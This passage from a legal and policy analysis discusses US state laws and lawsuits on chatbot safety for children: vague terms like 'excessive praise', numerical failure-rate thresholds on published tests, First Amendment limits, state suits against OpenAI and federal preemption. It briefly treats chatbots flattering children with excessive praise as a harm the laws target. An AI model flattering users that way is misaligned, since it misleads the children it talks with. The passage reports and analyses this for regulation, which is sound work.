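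California argued that family courts apply a child's "best interests" all the time. The judges replied that a family court examines one child's circumstances, whereas a company has to decide in advance what suits every child. That reasoning is a serious problem for Fraser and colleagues' proposed duty to act in users' best interests, at least if legislators leave the phrase undefined.

Washington's rule against excessive praise has a similar weakness. If a 12-year-old shares a drawing and the chatbot calls it brilliant, an operator can't tell from the statute whether that is excessive. "Unreasonable risk", the phrase in the August version of Adam's Law, is more established because courts use it in negligence cases, but judges demand more clarity when a law affects speech. By contrast, an operator can tell that a 70-minute session exceeds a one-hour limit, as long as the law defines when a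 new session begins.

Supporters of the Design Code think the problem is easy to fix. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity* argues that California could remove the vague terms and keep the substance of the rules. Johnson (2026), in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*, recommends that legislators define such terms clearly and focus on design features. Johnson is an adviser to Common Sense Media, which supported the Design Code in court. These recommendations work well for notifications but less well for flattery, because flattery consists of words.

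A numerical threshold helps with vagueness only if the law also defines what to count. "Excessive praise in no more than 4 of 10,000 conversations" is still vague if "excessive praise" is undefined. If the state publishes the format of the test conversations and a grading guide with examples, the operator can run a similar test before release and estimate its result. A threshold also addresses the judges' worry about a single child, because one bad reaction can't put the operator in breach.

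Limiting how often a chatbot writes something still restricts what it writes. If courts treat the replies as speech, the state must justify the limit as it would a ban. A numerical limit could help the state's case a little, because allowing some errors and letting the operator choose the method makes the rule look more narrowly tailored. The state would still need evidence that the replies harm children.

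Limits based on effects are difficult to follow because a company can't easily know in advance which design will have a prohibited effect on which user. Arkansas has prohibited social media designs that could "cause" a user to die by suicide, develop an eating disorder or become addicted. NetChoice is challenging that law too, according to MediaPost's *NetChoice To Court* (2026).

### Lawsuits that judge results

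The families suing chatbot companies don't need a statute that names a safeguard. Johnson notes that in March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for negligently designing addictive features. Plaintiffs will probably use that verdict as a model against chatbot companies. But the First Amendment also limits damages for speech, so these suits still face the question that Garcia left open.

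The eight states that sued OpenAI on 14 October rely on general consumer protection laws. They filed in separate state courts, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Accusing OpenAI of misleading people about ChatGPT's safety has a constitutional advantage, because the First Amendment doesn't protect a company's false advertising. It also makes OpenAI's own promises the standard, so a court can compare them with what ChatGPT did.

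OpenAI defends itself mostly by citing techniques, such as parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections, and it wants industry-wide rules. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the incidents in the complaints may predate August, when the company introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The states reply that the current version may be no safer, and Common Sense Media says some of its protections don't work as intended.

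These suits could still end with a list of required safeguards. The states want financial penalties and court-ordered protections, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). Meta's $18 billion settlement with nearly every state in August included new child safety measures, and Meta then urged its competitors to adopt similar ones. A settlement with OpenAI could instead require it to keep its failure rate on an independent test under a set limit. That limit would be much less likely to face a First Amendment challenge than the same limit in a statute, because OpenAI would have agreed to it.

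If a company's safety claims can be used against it in lawsuits, its lawyers may advise it to publish less about safety. A law that requires every operator to publish the same test results would keep companies from withholding them.

### Federal law and the exception for child safety

Federal law can override state law, a principle called preemption. NetChoice argued that two federal statutes overrode the Design Code: Section 230, which protects websites from liability for what other people post, and the law on children's online privacy. The district court thought neither argument was likely to succeed, partly because the parties had said too little about them. Section 230 looks even less useful to a chatbot operator, because the operator's own system writes the replies.

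President Trump wants a much broader override of state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on those laws. That December, Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told officials to draft federal legislation that would preempt them. Under the order, the draft should not preempt state child safety protections.

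The order alone can't cancel a state law, and Congress doesn't appear to have passed the proposed legislation. The exception applies only to that legislation, so the task force could in principle still challenge a child safety law. In late October, Levy reported that governors accept that Congress has broader powers to deal with AI's risks. A federal chatbot law could also displace state rules, depending on its wording.

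If Congress adopted the exception, Adam's Law and New York's second law would probably survive because they protect minors. New York's 2025 law and Rhode Island's would be at greater risk because they cover users of all ages. States would have a reason to limit their chatbot laws to minors, which would make those laws depend even more on age checks.
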